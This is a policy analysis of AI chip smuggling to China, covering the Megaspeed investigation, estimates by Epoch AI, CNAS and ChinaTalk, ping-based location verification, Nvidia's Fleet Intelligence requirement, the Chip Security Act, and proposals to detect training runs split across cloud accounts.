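The US government noticed Megaspeed early. Routine monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity that led to an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to The Jakarta Post's *US confirms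 probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about the company. If the New York Times is right, the monitoring identified a suspect, but the people who received the warning didn't stop the shipments.

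Nobody has proved that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the company says it complies with all laws. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reports that Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, but that its authorities questioned the chief executive in 2025 and did not find enough evidence to charge her. The American case was still under investigation in early December 2026.

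### Finding chips in public records

Investigators without access to Nvidia's or the government's files have also found restricted chips in China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, and traced a network of Megaspeed owners who may have ties to China.

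The purchases and shipments total about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents name. According to its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, buyers often include a few processors in large contracts covering many products, and the sellers are often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products.

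Some of the examples are weaker evidence of recent smuggling than the totals suggest. One is a tender that a university had not yet awarded. Another is a state institute's contract for four A100 chips, which a reseller could have imported legally before the United States restricted that model in October 2022. The study is better evidence that restricted chips are sold openly in China than of how many cross the border each year.

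### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has changed its public position on chip smuggling. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren charged that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had sworn there was no evidence of smuggling and had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded at the hearing that smuggling occurs, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

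Huang denies that Nvidia knew of the diversion. He told the committee that it happens far down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed after the company blocked some inspections. In his opening statement, quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

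His explanation is plausible, since a chip can change hands many times. But if he is right, the company with the most to lose from a scandal can't reliably track where its products end up, which is a reason for outside monitoring.

### Adding up the allegations

Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, starts from a list of 12 cases reported in 2024 and 2025, with quantities measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The 50,000 processors missing at Megaspeed, mostly from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, come to about 111,000 H100e. The list omits attempts known to have failed, so for Hao Global it includes only the 1,776 chips that reached China according to the plea deal.

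| Case | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Indictment; one of three defendants has pleaded guilty |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Under investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty pleas |
| Nine other cases | about 27,000 | about 27,000 | Mixed |
| Total, as Epoch AI rounds it | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

Two cases account for 89% of the computing power on this list. If Megaspeed's chips turned out to be in a warehouse, the total would fall by nearly two-fifths.

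Epoch AI adjusts the list's total both down and up. It adjusts down because some allegations are false or exaggerated. It assumes the reports are about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%, and adds separate discounts for particular cases. For example, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment is what the buyer spent on servers, some of which may never have reached China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did. For Megaspeed, it counts anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips.

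The second correction raises the figure to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI divides the reduced total by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists or investigators eventually discover. Its median estimate for this rate is about 25%. The 90% interval is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

Without the case-by-case discounts, the estimate is 282,000 × 0.8 divided by the detection rate. The last column of the table below also applies those discounts, using the middle of Epoch AI's range for Supermicro and for Megaspeed.

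| Detection rate | Without case discounts (H100e) | With mid-range discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 0.90 million | 0.61 million |
| 80% | 0.28 million | 0.19 million |

Epoch AI's own median by this method is about 530,000 H100e, well below the 0.90 million in the middle row. The case discounts account for most of the difference. With each discount at the middle of its range, Supermicro falls from 141,000 to about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed from 111,000 to about 55,000, which reduces the whole list to roughly 191,000. Multiplying that by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. The rest of the gap presumably comes from discounts on other cases and from how the simulation spreads probability within each range.

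### The detection rate

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimated total by eight, and no other assumption affects it as much. This assumption also has the least direct evidence. Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI draws on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these crimes more similar to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because chip smugglers leave financial records. One arrest can therefore expose years of earlier sales.

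That reasoning fits a front company that orders servers by the thousand, but it fits small dealers less well because they may leave few records and attract little attention. The borrowed rates also come from investigators with different powers and budgets. Epoch AI concedes that the evidence doesn't allow a confident choice between 10% and 80%.

Another test of the assumption is whether its implications are plausible. If the total of 530,000 H100e is right and the known cases account for about 153,000 after discounts, then about 377,000 H100e went to China without anyone outside government knowing. That could mean nearly three more schemes as large as the entire alleged Supermicro scheme, or many small ones. Neither seems absurd, given that the buyer in the Supermicro case was ordering servers as early as 2024 and the public learned of the charges only in March 2026.

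A detection rate of 25% would also overstate a smuggler's chance of being caught and punished. It counts every scheme that comes to light, including those that reporters learned about from anonymous brokers whom nobody has charged.

### Counting from the Chinese market

Epoch AI bases a second estimate on reporting about dealers in China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise, and reporters can talk to them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One dealer described customers who ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

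The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that there were between 38 and 150 dealers (90% confidence), each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year (95% confidence). For 2025, it widens the range to between 20 and 200 dealers because reporters published fewer counts. It also allows for larger sellers during the period when the United States was restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch AI scales the result up, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the trade.

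A rough estimate for 2024 takes the geometric midpoint of each range, which gives about 75 dealers selling 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 144,000. The full simulation can produce much higher totals because a few very large dealers raise the average. It also assumes that dealers' good and bad years partly coincide. If it treated dealers as independent, their errors would largely cancel out and the range would be far too narrow.

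This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The estimate from diverted shipments is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combines the two, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, which is based on firmer numbers. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

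The blended estimate is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, which would fall below 615,000 because the weighting favours the 530,000 figure. Epoch AI explains that it averages the simulated outcomes instead. Both sets of outcomes include some extremely large values, which pull the median of the averaged set upwards.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, which calls for more caution. The bottom of the combined range, 290,000 H100e, is higher than the bottom of either original range. This would be justified if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but the methods share some evidence. Five cases appear in both, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may be the same ones that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but its diversion estimate alone gives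 a 5% chance that the total is below 180,000.

### Large for China, small for Nvidia

Epoch AI says that the roughly 300,000 H100e in the allegations equal a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or made itself, which implies that those sources supplied about 1.2 million H100e. If another 660,000 H100e were smuggled, smuggling would account for about 35% of China's total. The share would be about a fifth at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and more than half at the top.

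The same 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. A chip seller could truthfully call that a small fraction of the market, and an official who wants to limit China's AI industry could call it a serious failure.

These figures cover only chips that physically entered China. They leave out chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. US rules generally allowed such rentals when Epoch AI made its estimate.

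### How far the estimates agree

Two earlier estimates give lower medians that fall within Epoch AI's range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, buy large quantities directly from manufacturers and send some to China.

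CNAS also looked for chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Among those that stated a quantity, server listings averaged about 1,200 processors and listings for separate cards averaged about 400. That implied roughly 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can advertise stock that doesn't exist, and several sellers can advertise the same stock.

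Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, used the CNAS figure to project smuggling in 2025. The table gives the three sets of medians as Epoch AI reports them, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
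| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

Combining the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures gives about 378,000 chips and 452,000 H100e over the two years. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 chips, which is 23% more, and 663,000 H100e, which is 47% more. Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, partly because the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after model on the Chinese market. ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of older H100s.

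The agreement among the three estimates of chip numbers is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. ChinaTalk's projection starts from CNAS's estimate, and the resale half of Epoch AI's model copies CNAS's method and some of its ranges. All three also draw on much of the same journalism. If reporters in 2024 overestimated the number of active dealers, that error would affect all three estimates. The evidence from indictments is more independent, which is a good reason for Epoch AI to give it more weight.

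### What more monitoring would have changed

These estimates all try to count chips that reached China, so we can't use them to work out how much smuggling there would have been with no monitoring, or with more of it. They don't capture buyers who gave up because a distributor asked too many questions, or dealers who switched to a legal product. Epoch AI's list even leaves out the $100 million in chips that Gatekeeper stopped, which is the clearest known example of prevention.

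The trend over time doesn't show whether enforcement is working either. Epoch AI's median estimate triples from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Enforcement may have failed, but Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to export rule changes that made smuggling more profitable. In this kind of model, better detection can also look like more smuggling. Suppose investigators uncover 150,000 H100e one year and 300,000 the next. If the detection rate is 25% in both years, smuggling has doubled from 600,000 to 1.2 million. But if better monitoring raised the rate to 50% in the second year, smuggling stayed at 600,000.

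Prices offer some evidence about deterrence. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two cases where it lists both prices, the markups are about 28% and 106%. These markups are a real-world counterpart to the cost of the detour in the earlier cost model, and they suggest that the ban and its enforcement together have made smuggled chips considerably more expensive but not unaffordable. But the markups also reflect ordinary shortages, and nobody has separated the effect of the ban from the effect of monitoring. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report whose headline said that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be unlikely in a severe shortage.

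A better estimate of the detection rate would require random inspections. Investigators now visit the buyers they suspect, so nobody can extrapolate from their findings to all exported chips. If BIS instead checked 2,000 exported chips chosen at random and found 3% missing, the true share would probably be between about 2.3% and 3.8%. The range would be wider in practice, because the known cases suggest that missing chips are concentrated among a few buyers, and BIS would have to visit many owners to find them. Repeating the inspections after a change in enforcement would show whether the missing share had fallen.

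BIS has little money for such a programme. Its yearly budget for all export enforcement is about $55 million, while CNAS puts the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases at $140 million.

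## Simulations and technical tests of tracking chips and workloads

Inspecting randomly chosen chips is expensive, mostly because inspectors have to travel to each data centre. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, chip companies also used to track shipments in person, with employees watching a production run and following the crates to their destination, which was expensive and open to abuse. If an agency could remotely verify a chip's approximate location, it could check many more chips, much more often.

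### Measuring distance by delay

Ping-based location verification (PLV) estimates a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signed number. The server checks the signature to make sure the right chip answered, and measures the delay. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

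A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. It has to go out and back, so a chip that replies within 5 ms is within 500 km of the server. The chip's owner can add delay but can't remove it. A microwave link carries signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a checker who suspected a purpose-built network would have to allow 750 km. With several servers, the checker can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

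Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a fast reply limits how far away a chip can be. A slow reply proves much less. Congestion, indirect cable routes and the signing itself all add delay, so a chip 100 km away may reply as slowly as one 2,000 km away. PLV can therefore confirm that a chip is near its registered site, but it can't show that a missing chip is in China.

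Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there can't respond to a Singapore server in less than 26 ms. If a chip registered in Singapore has always responded in 3 ms and then starts taking 40 ms, someone may have moved it, or its owner may have changed networks. Moves across a land border are harder to rule out. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there can rule out a move across the border only if the chip responds in under 2 ms.

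*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favored the delay method over GPS because GPS, though more precise, is easier to fake. A separate briefing with the same title, informed by interviews with seven academics, puts the delay method's median error at under 100 km. That is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, though half the estimates would be off by more than the median.

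Internet addresses are weaker evidence than either. In October 2026 the security firm Lava read monitoring pages that operators had left open to the public and found 4,724 Nvidia processors on Chinese addresses, including 32 restricted B300s. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) quotes Lava's warning that locating chips by address "is not definitive", because an operator elsewhere can route traffic through China. Someone hiding chips in China could also route traffic through another country. With PLV, relaying traffic only makes the reply slower.

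### CSET's comparison of pings and inspections

The most detailed comparison of tracking methods comes from Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Feldgoise about it. The team examined five families of methods:

- physical inspections
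- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management software
- geolocation, which includes GPS, PLV and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and PLV met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The replica servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case suggest that even a physical inspection is secure only if the inspector checks the hardware itself rather than just counting boxes.

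CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the expected number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than PLV.

An example with invented numbers shows why pings might consistently outperform inspections. Suppose exported chips sit at 2,000 sites and a visit costs $5,000. A budget of $1 million would pay for 200 visits, enough to cover a tenth of the sites. IAPS estimates that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It could reach every chip that was switched on and had the software. If the missing chips were spread evenly across the sites and inspectors found every one at the sites they visited, pings would still do better as long as they detected more than a tenth of the missing chips. Good tips about where to inspect would help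 BIS close some of the gap.

All 10 million scenarios come from one model with different inputs, so a mistake in its structure would affect every one of them, and they shouldn't count as 10 million separate pieces of evidence. The model also can't establish how often a capable smuggler would evade the pings, which somebody would have to measure in a trial. A cheap method can score well on detections per dollar even when it finds few chips.

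Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that PLV has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. He considers complete prevention impossible and wants enforcement to reduce diversion by finding and disrupting large smuggling rings. The CSET team recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria, with physical inspections to follow up on the ping results.

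That combination makes sense because a failed ping is ambiguous. The owner can say that the chip broke or is in storage, and only a visit will show whether that is true. PLV would mostly help BIS decide which of the 2,000 sites to visit.

### How a smuggler could pass the test

PLV depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then put the key in a small computer in Malaysia, which would answer every ping in a few milliseconds while the chip was used in China. The server would receive a valid signature and a fast reply, but neither would show where the chip was.

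Tee and Happel propose identifying each processor by tiny differences in its hardware, which are harder for a smuggler to copy than a cryptographic key. Their prototype re-identified processors with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. But small tests can't reveal a low error rate, which would still matter for a large fleet. If the method wrongly rejected one chip in 10,000, a single check of a million chips would produce about 100 false alarms.

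The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports tracking, concedes that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fake than tamper-proof mechanisms built into the chip. But it argues that tamper-proof mechanisms would probably need much more research, while pings could already deter large projects because their owners would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

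That argument is strongest if every chip takes a skilled person hours in a laboratory. It would be much weaker if one team found a flaw that exposed the keys of a whole chip model, because each chip would then take almost no work. Small buyers have an easier time in either case, since they only need to fake a few locations.

In the earlier cost model, even an imperfect check makes diversion more expensive, because the smuggler needs a way to answer pings for the life of the chip. But the added cost applies only to chips that have the software and whose owners are required to use it.

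### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia has had chip-location software since 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes the early version as an optional update that estimated a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned it first for Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The software is weak against smugglers because it is optional and they won't install it.

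On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use the tool, called Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips were still there.

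Each data-centre processor carries a digital certificate from the factory, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which relays reporting by The Register. Software collects the chip's power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay. The chip signs these data and sends them to Nvidia, and auditors can compare the result with the site named on the export licence.

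The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If all of them were Blackwells, they would supply about 220,000 H100e, based on the 2.2 H100e each implied by Epoch AI's figures for Megaspeed. That is roughly 1% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported 136,000 processors. Some of the 100,000 may also be in countries where smuggling isn't a concern, since customers could already install the tool anywhere.

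Coverage should grow as the requirement takes effect, and the requirement targets the right kind of buyer. Both Megaspeed and the unnamed company in the Supermicro indictment bought servers in Southeast Asia on a huge scale. A replica server can't sign a message, so replicas like those in the indictment would have failed this check if the buyer counted as a neocloud.

Other cases fall outside the rule. Hao Global posed as a domestic American customer, and the Chinese universities in the C4ADS study often bought from small resellers. The rule also leaves Nvidia running the servers that check its own customers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping them, so how well the rule works depends heavily on how often BIS audits the results and whether it sees the raw measurements.

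### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make chip tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced chips and to study further safeguards. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion.

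The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but agreed in technical discussions that they could implement the tracking. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) both relay that interview and report that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

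Foster wants the bill to pass, and no document supports his account, so Nvidia's announcement two weeks later is better evidence. Nvidia requires foreign clouds to verify chip locations, so it evidently believes those locations can be measured. The association's objection may still hold for a stronger requirement, such as tracking that still works despite a determined attack on the hardware, because no public test has shown that this is possible.

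Political efforts to control chips moved faster than the engineering. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount how a bipartisan push for chip controls gained strength from reports about Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the Act, but *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 11 November 2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

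Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the Act in the final defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still had to pass this one.

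Eastland reports that the Act is set to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism. The choice between them could decide how much the Act achieves, because CSET concluded that inventory tools don't meet its security criterion. If the Commerce Department accepts an ordinary inventory report, in which the owner's software lists the owner's chips, a smuggler could satisfy the law with false entries. Fleet Intelligence does more, using signed messages and network delay, but other chipmakers' tools might not.

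The Act's supporters and critics also disagree about privacy. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a government backdoor, and says pings don't reveal what a chip is computing. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as a backdoor, which Nvidia denies.

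The advocacy group is right about a bare ping, which contains a signature and a delay. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including power use, which researchers have proposed using to infer what a data centre is doing. The Lava findings point to a more ordinary risk, because the open pages came from another Nvidia monitoring tool that operators had failed to secure. A customer might reasonably accept location checks but object to sending Nvidia a continuous record of how hard its chips are working.

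### Chips that need permission to run

Tracking leaves a diverted chip working, and American agents can't seize a server in Shenzhen. Stricter designs would make the chip itself respond.

| Design | What happens to a diverted chip | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ping with reports only | It keeps working | Someone has to act on the alert |
| Ping with throttling | It slows down after failing checks | Slow networks also penalise honest owners |
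| Geofencing | It refuses to run outside a permitted area | It needs a trustworthy measure of location |
| Expiring licence | It stops when its allowance runs out | It needs new hardware and a reliable issuer |

The briefing based on academic interviews includes throttling chips that fail a location check. An expiring licence goes further, because the chip stops working unless someone renews the licence. The scattered security blocks that Ansari describes would work this way.

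Expiring licences solve PLV's problem with disconnected chips. Disconnecting a tracked chip triggers only an ambiguous alert, but a disconnected chip with a 90-day licence stops working after 90 days. If the chip would otherwise have run for five years, the smuggler gets about 5% of its working life, and a buyer would presumably pay much less for it. The smuggler's best response is to attack the licence mechanism or trick the issuer into renewing the licence, so the issuer still needs to know where the chip is and who has it.

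Comparable mechanisms already exist in other products. CNAS (2024) notes that iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses one to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The Google example offers limited reassurance about smuggled chips, because Google owns its chips and wants the check to work, while a smuggler has physical access to the chip and a strong motive to disable the check.

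A remote off-switch also creates new dangers. An attacker who took over the licensing system could disable many chips at once, and so could a fault in the system. A foreign government would have to trust Washington not to use the switch in a trade dispute. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether the rest of the world can accept those risks, and buyers who can't will look for another supplier. The Chip Security Act avoids the issue for now because, according to the CAIS Action Fund, it requires neither kill switches nor geofencing.

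*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests encouraging the use of security features by setting higher export caps for chips that have them built in. These controls could be narrower than broad bans and drive fewer buyers away from American technology. The higher caps would appeal to buyers in countries that face a cap, but not to buyers who already get as many ordinary chips as they want.

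### Training runs split across accounts

A chip can stay where it should be and still do work that its user wants to hide. A developer could try to avoid a reporting threshold by renting computing power and dividing one training run into jobs that each look too small to report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, by analogy with money launderers who break up large payments.

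The developer might run the pieces one after another, handing the half-trained model from account to account. It might run them side by side on several clouds that exchange updates. Or it might disguise the training as something else, such as weather forecasting. Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers could detect all of these if five assumptions hold:

1. Fewer than ten providers can run frontier training.
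2. Each provider records the hardware and time a customer uses, the bandwidth between machines, and the data entering and leaving.
3. Each provider knows who its customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
5. The developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

Providers already record most of this, but they don't yet pool it across companies and countries. The paper describes this lack of pooling as mainly a political problem.

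Detection has two stages. A provider compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, the paper suggests flagging single jobs of 10^24 or more. 1,000 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 operations at the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume.

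The system then adds up a customer's flagged jobs. It combines jobs that run in sequence, and parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total or the combined speed exceeds its limit, the customer gets an inspection. The speed limit is meant to catch anyone who could finish a frontier model within about three years, after which the model would be out of date. Reaching 10^26 operations in three years takes about 3,500 H100s at the same utilisation.

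That limit may have looked safely high when few companies had that many chips. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would fill more than 5,000 clusters of that size, and many of those chips run ordinary services for customers. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect that only a handful of companies could finance frontier training. With thousands of candidates, inspections would take much more work.

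The paper reports no experiments and relies on reasoning. Its best argument is that a developer can disguise a training job by adding fake activity but can't remove the operations, speed and bandwidth that training needs, so the job still exceeds the thresholds. That seems right for a single job in a single data centre. According to the paper, the public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training, so nobody could properly test the classifier on them.

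Seferis and Fist acknowledge that parallel jobs are the weak point of their method. Ordinary training exchanges updates about as large as the model after every step. Researchers have cut that traffic by a factor of about 500, but only on models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and with four servers of eight H100s each. Seferis and Fist doubt that this will scale, and say their method fails only if the data exchange falls almost to zero.

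The margin may be thinner than that. Training a model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, would move 200,000 terabytes if it exchanged 2 terabytes at each of 100,000 steps. If providers set the alarm at a thousandth of that, or 200 terabytes, a 500-fold reduction in traffic would leave 400 terabytes and still trigger it, but a further threefold reduction, to 133 terabytes, would not. Providers could lower the threshold, but more innocent customers would then exceed it. The low-traffic experiments that the paper cites date from 2023 and 2024, and research on training across separate sites has continued since.

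The second stage adds up jobs by customer, so it will catch a developer that opens ten accounts under its own name. If the developer uses ten shell companies instead, they will appear as ten customers unless identity checks reveal the common owner. The smuggling cases suggest that shell companies are easy to set up. Companies that own their data centres, or that run smuggled chips, don't appear in cloud providers' records.

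### Who is using the chip

Location data is mainly useful for enforcing rules about where chips can be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The location pings would look the same in both cases, and also whether the customer was designing a drug or a cyberattack.

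This gap is large because customers can rent chips remotely, without the chips ever moving. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the Commerce Department authority over such rentals. Enforcing it would require records of who the customers are, which the Chip Security Act doesn't provide.

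A method published in November 2026 examines a finished model for evidence of the type of chip used to make it. Before training, software fills a model with pseudorandom numbers in an arrangement that depends on the type of chip. The researcher Will Depue found that traces of these numbers can survive training. Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that he reproduced 445 complete rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting numbers, bit for bit, on a Blackwell B300, while an older H100 did not give the same result. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware, and its results matched the named hardware in every case.

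Depue found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. Unlike pings, these traces identify who used the chips, but the test works only when a developer publishes the model's parameters. A developer who knew about the test could also evade it by generating the starting numbers on a different chip. A Blackwell trace doesn't prove smuggling either, because the companies might have rented the chips in Malaysia, where all the chips could have answered their pings on time.

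## What happened when export and cloud rules changed

The US government has changed its rules on selling and renting AI chips several times since 2023. Each change allows a comparison of what buyers did before and after, but only a rough one, because new chips were coming out and Chinese policy and American politics were changing at the same time.

### The H20, restricted and released

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its limits in October 2023. Its TPP of about 2,400, compared with about 15,800 for an H100, kept it below the licensing threshold. The H20 is more useful than its TPP suggests because its memory is faster than an H100's, and memory speed often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model.

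In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a licence too. The Financial Times reported in July that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in the three months after the licence requirement. The smuggled chips included B200s, H100s and H200s, which are more powerful than the H20 and were already off limits. This looks like displacement, with buyers who could no longer get the H20 legally turning to smuggled chips.

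But the newspaper had no matching figure for the three months before. By mid-2025 Nvidia was shipping many more Blackwells, so smugglers had better chips to divert, and DeepSeek's R1 had set off a rush for computing power in China that January. Either change could have increased smuggling even if the rules had not changed.

Even if all $1 billion of smuggled chips had replaced lost H20s, they would not have made up for the loss. That amount is 22% of the $4.6 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in April 2025, though some of those sales were probably stockpiling.

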